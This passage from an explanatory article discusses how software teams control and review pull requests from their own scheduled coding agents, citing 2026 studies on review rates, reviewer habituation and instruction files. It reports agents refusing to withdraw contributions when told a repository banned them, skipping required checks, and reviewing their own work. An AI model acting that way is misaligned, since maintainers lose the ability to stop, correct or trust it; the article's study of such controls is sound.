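| Instructions behind the change | Can read and edit them | Usually can't see them |
| Stopping | Turns the agent off | Closes the pull request or blocks the account |
| Who has the problem | Possibly nobody | Possibly a user who ran into it |

The settings in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* show how detailed this control can be. By default, a workflow can open one pull request per run, always as a draft, with changes to at most 100 files. It can't change the project's dependency list, its CI configuration or the agent's own instruction files. The agent only records the pull request it proposes, and a separate program with limited permissions opens it, so the limits hold whatever the agent writes.

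Two of the defaults could surprise a team. The limit of one pull request per run doesn't cap how many are open at once, so an agent that runs daily could have seven waiting after a week. The team can set an expiry date, or have the workflow skip a run while earlier work is open. These pull requests also don't trigger CI unless the team sets that up.

A program should enforce the limits, because agents don't reliably follow an instruction to stop. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), researchers told four agents that a repository banned AI contributions and asked them to withdraw their work. Each agent kept its contribution in most cases. An off switch should therefore cut off the agent's access or cancel its schedule. GitHub lets a team set a date after which a workflow won't start again.

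The team's main disadvantage is that nobody outside it has backed the change. Casual contributors were often fixing a problem they had run into themselves, so even a clumsy patch was some evidence that the problem mattered. An agent that reports an overlong file has had no trouble with it. The first of the five review questions, whether the problem is real, can therefore be harder to answer when the change comes from the team's own agent than when it comes from a stranger.

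The team may also feel pressure to accept. It has paid for the agent, a colleague may have set it up, and refusing finished code can seem wasteful. This is mostly inference, because researchers have studied how people review agents' changes in general, including the many that somebody requested. A team can also ignore the agent, as the students did when few of them felt responsible for their refactoring bot's pull requests.

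### How people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the agentic pull requests in AIDev's subset. It found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, and 15.9% had visible human participation. People probably reviewed some of the other 84% without leaving a visible record.

The gap disappears when Duma and colleagues compare agentic and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the 9,616 agentic pull requests and 30.8% of the 5,574 human-written ones. The low overall figure probably has more to do with which repositories use agents than with reviewers neglecting agents' work.

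About 26% of people's comments on agentic pull requests were commands to an agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests. A reviewer can give such a command without judging the rest of the code.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). A person reviewed an agent's code in only 6,519 of them. These conversations were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments, so they had about one extra comment for every five conversations. A few were much worse. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some edits into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

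Among conversations about agents' code that had ended after the first round of human comments, about half led to a related change to the code, much the same as for human-written code. Counting all conversations, 17.5% of those about agents' code ended with a related change, compared with 47.6% for human-written code, but two thirds of those about agents' code hadn't ended by then.

More worryingly, reviewers' first comments asked for help understanding the code or the reasons for it in 31% of conversations about human-written code, but only 17% of those about agents' code. Reviewers were also more likely to tell an agent than a person what to do without asking a question or naming a fault. That may be efficient when a person has specified the task, but when nobody has, the reason for the change is the first thing to check.

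*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort 19,450 review comments on 3,177 pull requests from AI agents by topic. About 38% concerned features and whether the logic was right. Another 36% concerned code structure, documentation or style, and 10% asked the agent to undo something. Security was the main topic in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of merged ones.

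These figures reflect what agents notice as well as what people notice. Duma and colleagues found that agents had written 72% of the review comments in the same subset, and Haider and Zimmermann don't appear to have separated those comments from the ones people wrote. Still, a team could prevent many of the comments on style and documentation with a formatting tool or a written instruction, which would leave reviewers more time to consider whether the change is worth having.

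### Does attention fade?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agentic pull requests. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that pull request size didn't explain the rise in approvals either.

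Reviewers may have become careless, but the agents also received updates during those months, so reviewers may reasonably have approved more changes because the code was better. The study has no measure of code quality that could distinguish between these explanations.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more encouraging trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agentic pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. Both findings could be true, since more changes can get a human review while regular reviewers look less closely at each one.

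Agarwal and colleagues also found that in 40.1% of agentic pull requests, the developer who started the agent was the only person who had examined the change. The equivalent share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. With a scheduled agent, the developer may be the colleague who set it up and wants it to succeed, which is a good reason to have somebody else review the change.

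Adding a second agent doesn't guarantee independent review. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 94% of the conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code involved an agent reviewing its own work. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking some changes after a long run of approvals. Their study didn't test either measure, but a team can adopt both without changing the agent.

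Team habits probably matter a lot. Russo found that whether an agent's pull request received any review or comment depended heavily on the repository. Only seven of 316 repositories had a stated policy on agents' contributions.

### Can a refusal improve the next change?

Explaining a refusal to a stranger's agent often achieves nothing because nobody saves the explanation. With its own agent, a team can add the explanation to the instructions the agent reads before every run. GitHub says that edits to the instructions in its workflows take effect on the next run.

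*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent checks its work against a list of rules and a person then reviews it. If the reviewer points out a kind of mistake that could happen again, the team adds a rule, with the reason and a link to the original comment. In one case, a reviewer noticed that a new internal connection was missing from a security list, so the team added a rule requiring the agent to put every such connection on that list.

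The best example of refusals changing later submissions comes from Aspire, a ten-person Microsoft team that builds tools for distributed applications. The team's post on GitHub's blog describes an agent that runs after each merged product change, decides whether users need new documentation, and drafts it if so. Someone who reviewed the original feature then reviews the draft.

The first version of the agent proposed documentation for internal changes that users would never see, and the team closed nine of its 69 pull requests. The team then tightened the definition of a user-facing change and added examples of what to leave out. In the 30 days to 2 June 2026, the agent ran 396 times and opened 82 pull requests, and the team merged them all.

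If the team had still been refusing 13% of proposals, the chance of 82 merges in a row would be about one in 100,000. So luck doesn't explain the improvement, but a newer model or less demanding reviewers might. An agent can also raise its merge rate by proposing less, and the rate wouldn't show whether any of the 314 changes it skipped needed documentation.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that saved project knowledge helps. GitHub (2026) describes a memory feature that lets Copilot store facts about a repository and check them against the current code before using them. According to Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*, developers merged 90% of Copilot's pull requests with the feature and 83% without it. But the memories cover all kinds of facts, such as how a project writes its logs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect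 of recording refusals. Memories also expire after 28 days, so a lasting decision, such as "we don't want this feature", belongs in the instruction file.

Many teams correct these files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) classed 48.2% of changes to Copilot's instruction files as reactive, meaning they were associated with problems such as an agent's mistake. But 40.4% of the instruction files in its maintenance sample had only one recorded modification. Some of those files may still be accurate, but a team that never updates its file loses this advantage over a maintainer dealing with strangers.

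An agent can also ignore a rule in the file. In the compliance experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex ran a project's required checks 4% of the time unaided. When a message after the first attempt named the rule it had broken, it ran them in all 27 cases. Anthropic's Sonnet model went from 37% to 90%. A team can therefore make a recorded refusal more effective by adding an automatic check that sends the work back when the agent breaks the rule.

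### A worked example: three copies of the same function

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, validation or an owner. The made-up procedure below deals with most of that work before the agent writes much code.

A company runs an agent that looks for duplicated code in its billing program every Monday. The agent finds that the import, invoice and reporting code each have their own copy of a function that reads dates from customers' files, and nobody has asked for a change.

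The agent files a short proposal instead of a pull request. It suggests replacing the copies with one shared function, about 90 lines in total, without changing what the program does. It links to two bugs from the past year that developers had fixed in one copy and missed in the others. Without those bugs, the team might have refused in a couple of minutes, because duplicated code that never changes does little harm.

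Priya, who maintains the import code, agrees to review the work and look after the shared function. If nobody had volunteered within a week, the proposal would have closed automatically. The agent has its own account, so an approval from Priya's account means that she approved the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where agents acted through people's accounts. That arrangement makes an approval much weaker evidence that a person looked at the change.

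The existing tests pass, but they cover only ordinary dates. Priya has the agent run the old and new functions on 20,000 dates from past files. The results differ for 12, all blank. The invoice code treats a blank date as today, while the other two copies report an error. Some customers rely on the invoice code's behavior for same-day invoices, so the shared function needs an option to keep it. The existing tests would have been enough for a change to a log message, and Priya might also have asked for a second reviewer if the code moved money.

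The agent is allowed only one open pull request at a time, so it starts with the reporting code, where a mistake would do the least harm. It moves to the import code after Priya merges the first change, and leaves the invoice code until last. The old copies stay in place for two weeks after that. The team can undo each step separately, and no step alters stored data, because undoing a code change wouldn't restore it.

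The next week, the agent proposes combining two error messages that look almost the same. The team refuses because translators need them separate, and adds that reason to the instruction file. If the agent proposes the change again, the team knows the rule needs rewording or an automatic check.

Some of these steps have more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Evidence | What is still inference |
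|---|---|---|
| Proposal before code | GitHub merged 79% of refactoring pull requests that began as issues | That the team would have merged fewer without the issues |
| Named owner | Many surveyed reviewers wanted a known person to maintain AI-written code | That a named owner finds more faults or keeps the code in better condition |
| Evidence matched to the risk | Agents' own tests often check little, and reviewers ask for evidence that fits the change | That comparing results on old data would catch most faults in a refactoring |
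| Limit on open changes | A limit of four kept the student team's bot from adding to its backlog | That people review more carefully when fewer changes are waiting |
| Easy reversal | None of the studies above tests it | That small, separate steps reduce the harm from a bad merge |
| Refusals in the instructions | GitHub's Aspire example, and indirectly the memory experiment | That it works as well for refactoring as for documentation |

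The whole procedure would be excessive for fixing a misspelled comment. The team could let the agent collect such fixes into one pull request a month, which a person can read in a few minutes and close if the fixes aren't worth merging.
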